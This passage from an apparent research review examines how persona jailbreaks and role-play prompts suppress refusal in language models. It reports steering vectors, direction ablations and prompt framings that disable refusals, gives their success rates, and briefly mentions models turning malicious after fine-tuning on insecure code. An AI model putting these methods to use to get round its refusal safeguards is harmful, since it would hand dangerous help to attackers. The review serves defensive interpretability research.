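| Immersion, brief signal mostly before the reply (Gemma) | 8% | 91–100% | 100% |
| Immersion, active while a character speaks (Gemma) | 4% | 45–100% | 100% |
| Immersion (Llama) | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% |

The role-played personas kept many of the Assistant's features and added immersion features. One Assistant feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of the replies from the Assistant and from every persona, including the dog. Another, which makes a speaker describe itself as artificial, was active in at least 47% of the replies from each persona, even though two of them were supposed to be human. Characters in stories had the immersion features but almost none of the Assistant's traits.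 When the researchers suppressed the immersion features during role-play, the model sounded more like an Assistant trying to portray a character than like the character.

The experiment's design may partly explain the shared core. Every persona was replying to an emotional user, and validating that user's feelings is a natural response whoever is speaking. The researchers suggest that the missing traits are probably absent in stories because the model has no reason there to reassure the user or offer help. However, the design doesn't easily explain why a janitor persona would activate a feature for being artificial.

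If the result holds more widely, it changes how to interpret movement along the Assistant Axis. Suppose the average activation for the default Assistant is $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is a core that it shares with the personas and $\mathbf{s}$ is whatever it has alone. Let the average for the personas be $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{p}$, where $\mathbf{m}$ is immersion and $\mathbf{p}$ is the personas' own traits. The axis is the difference between the two:

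$$(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}) - (\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{m} + \mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{p}.$$

The core cancels out, so the axis can't show how much of the Assistant a character retains. A model's projection onto the axis could fall because the model is playing a character more fully, even if it has lost none of its Assistant features. Real activations don't divide this neatly, and the Assistant's traits were somewhat weaker in the personas. But a low projection alone doesn't show that another character has replaced the Assistant.

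The personas resembled the Assistant in different ways. The English teacher was the closest of the four personas in tone and subject matter, but the features for the Assistant's identity and habits were strongest in the robot.

None of the four personas was harmful, and the prompts weren't jailbreaks. They only told the model who it was, for example "You are a dog named Poppy". A persona jailbreak may also say that the character has no rules and despises the ones the Assistant follows. Such a prompt could suppress the core as well as add immersion. The fine-tuning experiments show that Assistant features can weaken when a model becomes malicious. Nobody has yet repeated the feature analysis with a criminal character who gives harmful help.

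The researchers found that models can become immersed without a role-play prompt. They had another language model play an emotional user in 12 ten-turn conversations. Gemma's immersion feature was strongly active from the first reply. Llama's started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. In three of the 12 conversations, Llama still kept refusing on safety grounds, so immersion does not always override refusal.

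## How a change of persona affects refusal

When a persona jailbreak works, the model plays another character and stops refusing. But Llama sometimes kept refusing while immersed in a character, so proponents of the role-play view have to explain how a change of character can stop a refusal. Researchers can study this in a model's activations because refusal, like the Assistant persona, has its own direction there.

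### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single refusal direction in each model's activations. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Most later work on how jailbreaks affect refusal uses some version of this direction.

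Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. But steering along any of them had a similar effect, in which more refusal came with more needless refusal. An analysis with SAEs suggested that the different kinds share a core set of refusal features, and that other features shape the style of each kind.

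Post-training seems to create most of the refusal mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal direction in the finished OLMo-3-7B model with a direction computed from the same contrast in its base model. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, about twice the upper end of what chance would produce. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and changed less in post-training, with a similarity of about 0.76 before and after. So if a persona jailbreak calls up a character from pretraining, that character has to interfere with a mechanism that developers added later.

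### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognise the harm, or despite recognising it. The difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests could reflect either recognition or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by reading activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused much less often when the closing markers were missing.

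When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. Activations at the earlier position therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the later position whether the model will refuse it. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

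Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by asking models if a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the correct answer to a harmful request is now an agreeable word. The table shows their two examples.

| Request in the question | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
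|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement in both cases. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the judgement, but the test is weaker evidence for this. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for both requests, so it may simply favour that word. If so, the answer for the cake would be "No" even if the model's judgement had changed to dangerous. A reader of their online post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out in a comment that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly producing words associated with refusal.

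A harmfulness direction can also reflect a trivial difference between harmful and harmless requests, such as how they end. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of the harmful requests used to find the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, projections onto the direction mostly reflected which token came last. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the form of the harmful and harmless requests and averaging over all their tokens, as Chowdhury and colleagues do.

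*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals along these two directions in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful attack. A well-known persona jailbreak left the harm signal intact at the end of the request but suppressed the refusal signal before the answer began. Disguising a request as a coding task suppressed both signals. Rewriting a request to sound more acceptable suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, so an active refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

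Under the persona jailbreak, both signals were strong again while the model was writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that refusal returns too late to change the response. They measured each signal in the response at the token where it peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. They also plotted only successful attacks. The refusal signal could have dropped in failed attacks too, as a general effect of the persona prompt.

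### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether a persona vector can stop refusals when the prompt contains no jailbreak. They derived a vector for a trait they call "compliant" by contrasting instructions to give full, concrete answers with instructions to be evasive and withhold information. They added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28, while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

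They classified an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase near the start. They classified the remaining answers as harmful if at least one of two automated judges flagged them, and as degenerate if neither did.

| Condition | Llama: refusal | Llama: harmful | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
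| Same, then persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Same, then persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Same, then persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Same, then random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Steering almost eliminated refusal in Llama, but more than half of the answers were degenerate rather than harmful. Zhong and Li describe these answers as typically incoherent or off-topic. The category probably also includes some sensible, harmless replies, because 25.9% of Qwen's answers fell into it without steering. The steered models also gave coherent answers to all 50 ordinary questions they were asked. Even the answers that counted as harmful may not have been very useful to an attacker. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 means only generic background, the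 steered Llama's answers averaged 0.61 for leaked information.

The 96.8% refusal rate after removing the persona direction is less impressive than it looks, because Zhong and Li added the vector and removed its direction at the same layer, so the second edit simply undid the first. Removing the direction at layer 22 is a better test because two layers had already processed the steered activations. Refusal in Llama still recovered to 85.9% with removal at layer 22, but only to 49.8% with removal at layer 24. This fits the idea that the persona vector causes later layers to write changes in other directions, which removing the original vector can't reverse.

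The random direction is a weak control. An activation usually has a tiny component along a random direction, so removing that component changes little. Removing the vector for an unrelated trait, such as humour, would have been more informative.

Zhong and Li infer that the steered model still computes a refusal but doesn't express it. Besides removing the persona direction, their main evidence comes from trying to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction at different layers. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona vector, left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%. Adding it at layers 22 and 24, after the persona vector, raised the rate to 65.5% in Llama and to 70.0% in Qwen, about Qwen's normal level. They conclude that the persona acts as a gate in the late layers, where the model turns the refusal signal into behaviour.

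The experiment's design guarantees part of this result, because a vector added at layer 20 can't affect how earlier layers process the prompt. Any refusal signal from those layers must still be present. The experiment shows that interfering after layer 20 is enough to stop a refusal. A real jailbreak enters through the prompt and can affect every layer, so it might also prevent the signal from forming.

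One of the results also depends heavily on the choice of judge. When Zhong and Li added the refusal direction at layer 14, the share of Llama's answers classed as harmful rose to 95.8%. The model had stopped using the usual refusal phrases, but its answers contained almost nothing harmful, with an average score of 0.01 for leaked information.

### What a role-play prompt changes before the answer begins

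Chowdhury and colleagues studied actual role-play prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Their four prompts presented the request as part of academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical research. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% across models and benchmarks without the role-play, and from 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over the four prompts.

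To see what happened to the harm signal, they compared activations on harmful requests with activations on matched harmless ones. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the average difference without role-play and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ the average difference with it. Their measure of how much of the original signal remains is

$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the signal is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains there. For example, if $\mathbf{r} = (3, 4)$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (3, -1)$, then $\rho = (9 - 4)/25 = 0.2$. The value can fall because the difference shrinks, because it changes direction, or both, as in this example. Chowdhury and colleagues found both changes.

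When the role-play prompt removed a refusal, 75% to 80% of the signal in the late layers remained at the tokens of the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at the start of the answer. These ranges come from one benchmark and cover the three models that still refused some requests under the role-play prompt. A second benchmark showed the same pattern. The model appears to still represent the request as harmful, but with less influence from that representation where the answer begins. This agrees with what Chua and colleagues found for a persona jailbreak.

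However, role-play removed 60% to 74% of the signal at the start of the answer even when the model refused, depending on the model and the benchmark, so the weakening alone doesn't determine whether a jailbreak succeeds. Some of the comparisons also rest on few failed jailbreaks. With the academic prompt, Llama still refused only four requests on the first benchmark and stopped refusing 453. For every model except Gemma, the plain requests came with a standard system message that the role-play versions lacked. This difference is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Gemma showed it too and had no system message in either condition.

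Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how much the persona itself contributed. The table gives averages over three of the models, both benchmarks and all four prompts.

| Parts included with the request | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
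| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

If the effects added up, all three parts together would produce harmful help about 36% of the time, less than half the actual rate. The persona added only about 4 percentage points by itself but about 14 when the other two parts were present. Without the persona, the scenario and closing instructions still produced harmful help 65.8% of the time. The personas here are respectable professionals, such as an analyst and an officer, and a criminal who despises rules might contribute more.

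Changing the activations at the start of the answer brought refusals back. When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the part of the harm signal that role-play had removed, the best settings produced refusals to every request, a result they treat as exploratory. In a stricter test, they shifted activations towards their average when one part of the prompt was left out. They didn't use the test requests to build the shift, though most had appeared in earlier stages of the project. Undoing the effect of the scenario in prompts with no persona reduced harmful help by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Undoing the effect of the persona in the full prompt reduced it by 16 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and made almost no difference in the two Qwen models.

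These edits did not restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Undoing the effect of the scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The harm to users may be smaller than Gemma's increase indicates, because with the military prompt, 82% of its answers to harmless requests were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the edit, and only 9% were useful. After the edit, almost all of its answers to these requests contained a refusal, but more than 40% also offered useful help.

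Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the computations responsible for this in Llama. When they replaced the output of three attention heads in layer 15 with the heads' output without the scenario, harmful help fell by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, replacing the output of the multilayer perceptron in layer 10 had the largest effect of the parts they tested, reducing harmful help by 33.3 points. Both layers come well before layer 20, where Zhong and Li added their persona vector to the same model. The late gate that Zhong and Li describe can therefore be only part of how a role-play prompt prevents a refusal.

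### Acting on refusal and persona together

If a persona jailbreak both weakens refusal and keeps a character active, correcting only one may not be enough. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this mainly on Falcon-Mamba 7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They defined the persona direction as the change that a role-play prompt makes to the activations for a harmful request. They strengthened refusal, suppressed the persona, or did both. They repeated the test with a stronger persona jailbreak on Mistral 7B, a conventional model with attention.

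| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba: attack success | Mistral, stronger attack: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona achieved almost nothing by itself, but it made strengthening refusal much more effective. Bosco and Srinivasan found a likely reason in an earlier version of the defence that only strengthened refusal. That version raised the number of Falcon-Mamba's answers that opened with a refusal or disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200. At least 28 of those 169 still went on to give harmful help. The character description was still in the prompt, and it seems to have led the model to resume the persona as it wrote.

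The combination isn't a general solution. Against the ordinary role-play attack on Mistral, it reduced the success rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and the 5.0% for the stronger attack comes from a single run. Bosco and Srinivasan also note that their method does no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever a detector flags the request, but it is useful for showing that refusal and persona are separate problems.

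It also mattered where they measured the directions. The results in the table come from the output of individual layer components, before the model adds it to the residual stream. When they tried the same combination in Mistral's residual stream, the stronger attack succeeded 100% of the time. They explain this with geometry. The persona and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular in the output of the attention step, but in the residual stream their cosine similarity was about 0.75. If $c$ is the cosine similarity, adding a unit of refusal and then removing everything along the persona direction leaves

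$$1 - c^2$$

of the refusal. With $c = 0.75$, this is 0.44, so removing the persona cancels more than half of the added refusal. With $c = 0.1$, 99% of it remains.

Removing a persona direction restored most of the refusals in Zhong and Li's experiment but almost none in Bosco and Srinivasan's. The most likely explanation is the source of the persona. Zhong and Li added the persona as a single vector and described no character in the prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan left the character description in the prompt, where it could affect the model in many other ways. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a steered persona as a substitute for a persona jailbreak. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that safety evaluations are incomplete if they test only prompted personas.

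### Why the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction barely overlap

Zhong and Li measured cosine similarities at layer 20 and found that a push towards the Assistant does not directly increase refusal, and that a willingness to answer harmful requests does not lie in the direction away from the Assistant. Both might have been expected, because refusal is one of the Assistant's trained habits.

| Pair of directions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
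|---|---|---|
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |

Moving an activation 10 units towards the Assistant changes its projection onto the refusal direction by $10 \times (-0.118) = -1.18$ in Llama and by −0.6 in Qwen, which slightly weakens the refusal signal. The compliant persona also lies slightly towards the Assistant. Yet Lu and colleagues found that pushing larger models towards the Assistant made persona jailbreaks much less successful.

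The compliant persona's position is easier to explain, because its instructions ask for accurate, detailed answers like those of a textbook or a knowledgeable colleague, which is close to how the Assistant normally answers. The contrasting instructions describe someone suspicious and evasive, which the Assistant usually isn't. A model can therefore become more willing to answer without becoming less like the Assistant.

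Assistant-like traits don't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks either. One such trait is conscientiousness, which Lu and colleagues found at the Assistant's end of their trait space. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the personality described in the system prompt. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded 58% of the time when the prompt described a conscientious personality, compared with 2% when it described none. The same personality added only 4 points to a second attack's success rate and nothing to a third's. Without an attack, no personality led to harmful answers. Across these experiments, the projection of activations onto a direction related to refusal strongly predicted whether a jailbreak worked.

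One possible explanation for the weak link between refusal and the axis is that steering towards the Assistant mostly doesn't work through refusal. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the steered models usually gave a harmless answer to the question, and refusals rose only slightly. We would expect this if the axis and the refusal direction were nearly perpendicular. But this explanation doesn't account for the insider-trading conversation, where Qwen began refusing about half the time after drifting back towards the Assistant.

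Effects in later layers could explain those refusals. A cosine similarity compares two directions at one layer, but the layers above can combine them. Suppose a later layer produces a refusal of strength

$$\max(0,\; r - 2p),$$

where $r$ is the projection onto the refusal direction and $p$ is the projection onto a perpendicular persona direction. If $r = 4$, raising $p$ from 0 to 2 leaves $r$ unchanged but reduces the refusal from 4 to 0. Zhong and Li's steering experiment suggests that something like this can happen, because their compliant vector stopped nearly all of Llama's refusals despite a cosine similarity of only −0.180 with the refusal direction.

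A similarity this small doesn't quite rule out direct cancellation, though they argue that it does. A vector 15 units long with a cosine of −0.18 still lowers the refusal projection by 2.7. Whether this is a lot depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests normally lie along the refusal direction, which the cosine doesn't show.

The measurements may also not apply to the models that Lu and colleagues steered, which had 27 to 70 billion parameters. Zhong and Li built their own version of the axis from 88 traits, and its cosine similarity with the first principal component of those traits was about 0.52. Lu and colleagues' corresponding figure was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Zhong and Li also took the axis from whole responses but the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. This difference in position may matter less for refusal itself, because Chua and colleagues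 found that refusal directions from the prompt and from the response were closely aligned in Llama 3.1 8B.

The definition of a persona direction can matter far more. In the residual stream of the same Llama model, Bosco and Srinivasan found a cosine similarity of +0.65 between refusal and their persona direction, compared with Zhong and Li's −0.180. Bosco and Srinivasan's direction is the whole change in activations that a role-play prompt produces. Such prompts often contain openly transgressive language, which may resemble a harmful request and so strengthen the refusal signal. A stronger refusal signal is hard to reconcile with Chua and colleagues' finding that a persona jailbreak suppresses refusal in this model, though they measured only successful attacks and may have used different layers.

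Finally, the cosines may be too small to interpret. Zhong and Li compared them with the cosines for a random direction, which were all below 0.045 in size. A cosine of −0.118 is large compared with those, and with the typical cosine between random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations, which is $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. But Reblitz-Richardson found that activations near the end of the prompt vary mainly along about 10 dimensions in Llama and 9 in Qwen, and in 10 dimensions a typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that unrelated directions at that position could reach a cosine of about 0.51 in Llama and 0.42 in Qwen by chance, and all the values in the table are smaller than that. The comparison isn't exact for the Assistant Axis, which comes from responses, but it applies fairly well to the compliant persona and refusal. The similarity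 between refusal and the axis also changes sign in Qwen, where it is positive at several earlier layers.

The cosines are therefore compatible with the success of steering and capping, but they can't show how either method works. To find out, researchers could cap a model during a persona jailbreak and measure the refusal signal in the layers above the cap. If the signal rises before the answer begins, capping works at least partly by restoring refusal. If the signal stays flat but harmful answers become rarer, the model is giving harmless answers rather than refusing.

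## Whether the results hold in other languages and models

Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis using English prompts, in three models that had at most 70 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. People use chatbots in many other languages, and the strongest models are now larger and usually reason first. One study has since extracted the axis in 30 more languages and found that it varies a good deal between them. There is less evidence from larger and newer models, and much of it concerns behaviour rather than activations.

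### The axis in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris repeated the extraction in Qwen 3 32B for English and 30 other languages. They used 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated. Each axis is the difference between two averages in the same language, so features common to all text in that language should mostly cancel and shouldn't by themselves make the axes differ.

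The smaller set of roles and questions made little difference in English, where the resulting axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. The axes from two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969. The similarity between the English axis and those for other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743.

Yoo and colleagues compared these figures with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They used this share as a rough guide to how much text a model has learned from in each language.

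| Share of web pages | Languages besides English | Average cosine with the English axis | Role-play responses fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82.4% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 37.9% |

A language's web share correlated with how similar its axis was to the English axis (0.774). Web share correlated more strongly with the length of the axis (0.904), so the default Assistant and the other characters tended to be further apart in languages with more text on the web.

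Random variation can't explain why the Swahili and English axes have a similarity of only 0.378. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the two languages had the same true axis and the runs differed only through independent noise, we would expect a similarity of about $\sqrt{0.886 \times 0.969} \approx 0.93$ between them. But repeated runs wouldn't reveal a poor translation if both used it, and no native speakers checked the translations.

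Qwen stayed in character less often in languages with little web text, so the axes for those languages came from fewer responses. The trend still held when Yoo and colleagues included every response, with a correlation of 0.774. Similarity to English vocabulary did not explain the trend either. How Qwen splits text into tokens may explain part of it, because languages split into more tokens had axes less like the English one, even after accounting for web share.

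The same trends appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, although the correlation between a language's web share and its similarity to the English axis was weaker in Llama (0.482) than in Gemma (0.834). Yoo and colleagues suggest that the text in each language may describe assistants differently, or that developers may use fewer training conversations in some languages. They could not test either idea without the training data.

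Most of the axes still seem to have a similar meaning. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to say. In 26 languages, the first word it returned for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies".

Chinese is the main exception. It is one of the most common languages on the web, but its axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.621 with the English one. It averaged 0.509 with the other 29 non-English axes, which averaged 0.785 among themselves. The Chinese axis was also the longest, at 28.25 units compared with 23.17 for English. In Chinese, Qwen's default character is therefore especially distinct from its other characters, but it differs from them along an unusual direction.

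Qwen's developer is Chinese, and its models refuse or give false answers to some politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest the Chinese Assistant may therefore include some rule-following. They point out that "adherence" was among the words at its Assistant end. This is weak evidence, because the two words listed ahead of it were sexual terms from other European languages.

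### Steering and capping outside English

To test whether these differences affect jailbreaks, Yoo and colleagues used 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages other than English. They put each request after a well-known persona jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot. They also translated the jailbreak, because Qwen often replied in English when the jailbreak was in English. A judge model scored the answers, and only clear, useful help with the request counted as harmful assistance.

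Without steering, Qwen gave harmful assistance 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. This independently supports Lu and colleagues' steering result with a different jailbreak and different languages, although they had also used Qwen.

At least one language differed greatly from the average. Without steering, the jailbreak never produced harmful assistance in Chinese, so the average rate for the other eight languages was about 57.5%. Chinese was also the language where Qwen's default character was furthest from the others. This might mean that a more distinct Assistant is harder to dislodge, but Qwen may instead have had more safety training in Chinese.

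The language of the axis mattered less than one might expect from the cosines. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis produced harmful assistance 2.1 percentage points more often than using the English axis. When they steered towards the Assistant, the own-language axis worked slightly better at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

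Geometry alone would predict a bigger gap for some languages. Moving an activation 10 units along the English axis moves it only $10 \times 0.378 = 3.78$ units along the Swahili axis. If only the position on the Swahili axis mattered, English steering should be much less effective in Swahili. The nine-language average could hide a large gap in Swahili. Alternatively, the part of the axis that the languages share may produce most of the steering effect.

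Yoo and colleagues plot the results for their random control direction but don't state its harm rates, and their statistical tests compare only the own-language and English axes. The stated figures therefore don't show how much of the fall from 51.1% to 22.9% depended on the direction of steering rather than on the disturbance that steering in any direction would cause.

The language differences could matter more for activation capping, because a cap depends on an absolute position along the axis. Lu and colleagues set their floor using English responses. At the layers they capped in Qwen, the average default activation is above that floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore alter the default Assistant in those languages even during harmless conversations, and the corrections would tend to be largest in languages with the least web text.

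Yoo and colleagues suggest that the default Assistant in these languages is already closer to role-play, so a jailbreak doesn't have to move it as far. But a low projection could also reflect the language itself. Suppose the floor is 20, and in English the default Assistant is at 21 and the other characters average −2. If another language lowers every character's projection by 8, the default Assistant is at 13 and the other characters average −10. The Assistant is then below the floor, but the gap between it and the other characters is still 23, the same as in English.

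The harmful answers partly support their interpretation. On average, they were 12.7 units from the default Assistant in Italian and Vietnamese, but 7.6 units in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have less text on the web. However, Yoo and colleagues measured both distances along the English axis. Languages with less web text tend to have shorter axes that align less well with the English one, so even a complete change of character would look smaller in them.

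Whatever the reason for the low projections, a cap would need a separate floor for each language, and perhaps a separate axis. Yoo and colleagues did not apply the cap. Doing so could make persona jailbreaks less effective in Swahili, make ordinary Swahili answers worse, or both.

A model's refusal mechanism may transfer between languages more easily than its Assistant Axis does. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work that found roughly parallel refusal directions across 14 languages. However, another study found that an English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages.

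### Larger models and models that reason

Beckmann and Butlin note that the evidence for a compact persona space comes from one study of fairly small open models. Their own experiments used Qwen 3 32B again. They took a conversation in which Qwen had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and edited the stored information that its attention retrieves from its earlier replies, moving it along the Assistant Axis. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. This is further evidence that the axis affects which character Qwen plays, but it doesn't extend the finding to another model.

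Zhong and Li built similar axes in smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Many Are My Names* uses an axis in Gemma 3 4B, based on 40 neutral prompts that a user could just as plausibly send to the Assistant as to a persona such as a talking dog. That axis separates the Assistant from only a few personas, so it may not mean quite the same thing as one based on hundreds.

Lu and colleagues' three main models are all dense, meaning every parameter helps process every token. Many larger models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative multilayer perceptrons and send each token through only a few of them. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the attention layers in such a model still process every token, and that all the experts read from and add to the same residual stream. Researchers could therefore compute an Assistant Axis in the same way. They would need to repeat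 the PCA to find out whether this axis was also the main difference between characters. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, which is dense, the PCA did not give a clear Assistant direction.

The closest published measurement comes from Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts that uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. Costa and Vicente gave it 1,000 prompts, each describing a different persona, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in all 94 layers. They then calculated how many directions the activations effectively varied along, using the participation ratio

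$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component. If two components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. If one of the two has nine times the variance of the other, it is $100/82 \approx 1.2$.

In the final layer, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than the change after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only about half a point. This suggests that harmful training slightly narrows the range of characters near the model's output, but the result comes from only one training run of each kind.

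The experiment shows that researchers can measure differences between characters in a large mixture-of-experts model. But the participation ratio doesn't measure movement towards or away from the Assistant. If every character's activation shifted by the same amount, the ratio would stay the same. Costa and Vicente did not locate the default Assistant among the personas or test any jailbreaks. They also recorded activations before the model wrote anything, whereas a role vector averages activations over the model's responses.

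A reasoning model might plan in the Assistant's voice how to play a criminal, then answer as the criminal. Averaging activations over the whole response would mix the two, so researchers would need to measure the reasoning and the answer separately. A character can also appear in the reasoning, as sometimes happened with OpenAI's o3-mini after training on bad advice.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) provides some evidence that persona directions vary during reasoning. It traces eight persona vectors through the written reasoning of three reasoning models and one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. An "explorer" persona was essentially absent from the middle of the ordinary model's reasoning, but not from that of the other three. The eight vectors overlapped heavily, with an effective rank of 1.85 to 3.74 depending on the model (fully independent vectors would have a rank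 of 8). This resembles the compact persona space of the original study, but that study sampled 275 roles rather than eight chosen vectors, and none of the eight is the Assistant Axis.

Zeng and colleagues' work on gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, also concerns vectors for individual traits. No one appears to have published an Assistant Axis for any mixture-of-experts model, or for any model with its reasoning switched on.

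### Drift in the behaviour of frontier models

Outside researchers can't read the activations of most frontier models, but they can test how those models behave. For *ContextEcho*, researchers copied the context of a real coding session at 12 points and asked 23 models questions from each point, without affecting the session. The session had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps by the coding agent. One question asked for the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, the Assistant typically answers that it has no preferences, but after a long session a model may choose Python.

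A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). To separate the effect of the session's content from that of its length, the researchers also asked the questions after meaningless filler of the same length. They defined drift as the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. Drift was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models, and the models that drifted most and those that drifted least both included reasoning and non-reasoning models.

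In a later test on more sessions, the average drift was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models don't all drift less. However, the size and direction of the effect depend on the judge. In an audit with five judge models, the average drift ranged from −0.116 to +0.166.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become a different character. The models' answers to questions about their identity hardly changed, and a helpful assistant can have a favourite programming language. The benchmark also contains no jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the models that drifted most would be easier to attack.

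The one direct comparison with activations suggests that this drift should not be treated as movement along the Assistant Axis. Qwen 3 32B drifted in all 57 coding sessions that the researchers collected, by an average of 0.469 points. They measured how much the model's projection differed between a fresh conversation and the end of a coding session, then steered the model along Lu and colleagues' axis to reverse the difference. The projection recovered, but the Assistant score fell by 0.24 points instead of rising.

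This was a small test, with three steering strengths and an unsteered baseline at a single layer, and the researchers did not separately check whether steering made the answers less fluent. It doesn't contradict the finding that steering makes persona jailbreaks less harmful, because having a favourite programming language and helping a criminal are different behaviours. But a model's tone can change without that change depending on its position on the axis, so observing behavioural drift in GPT-6 or Claude can't replace measuring their activations.

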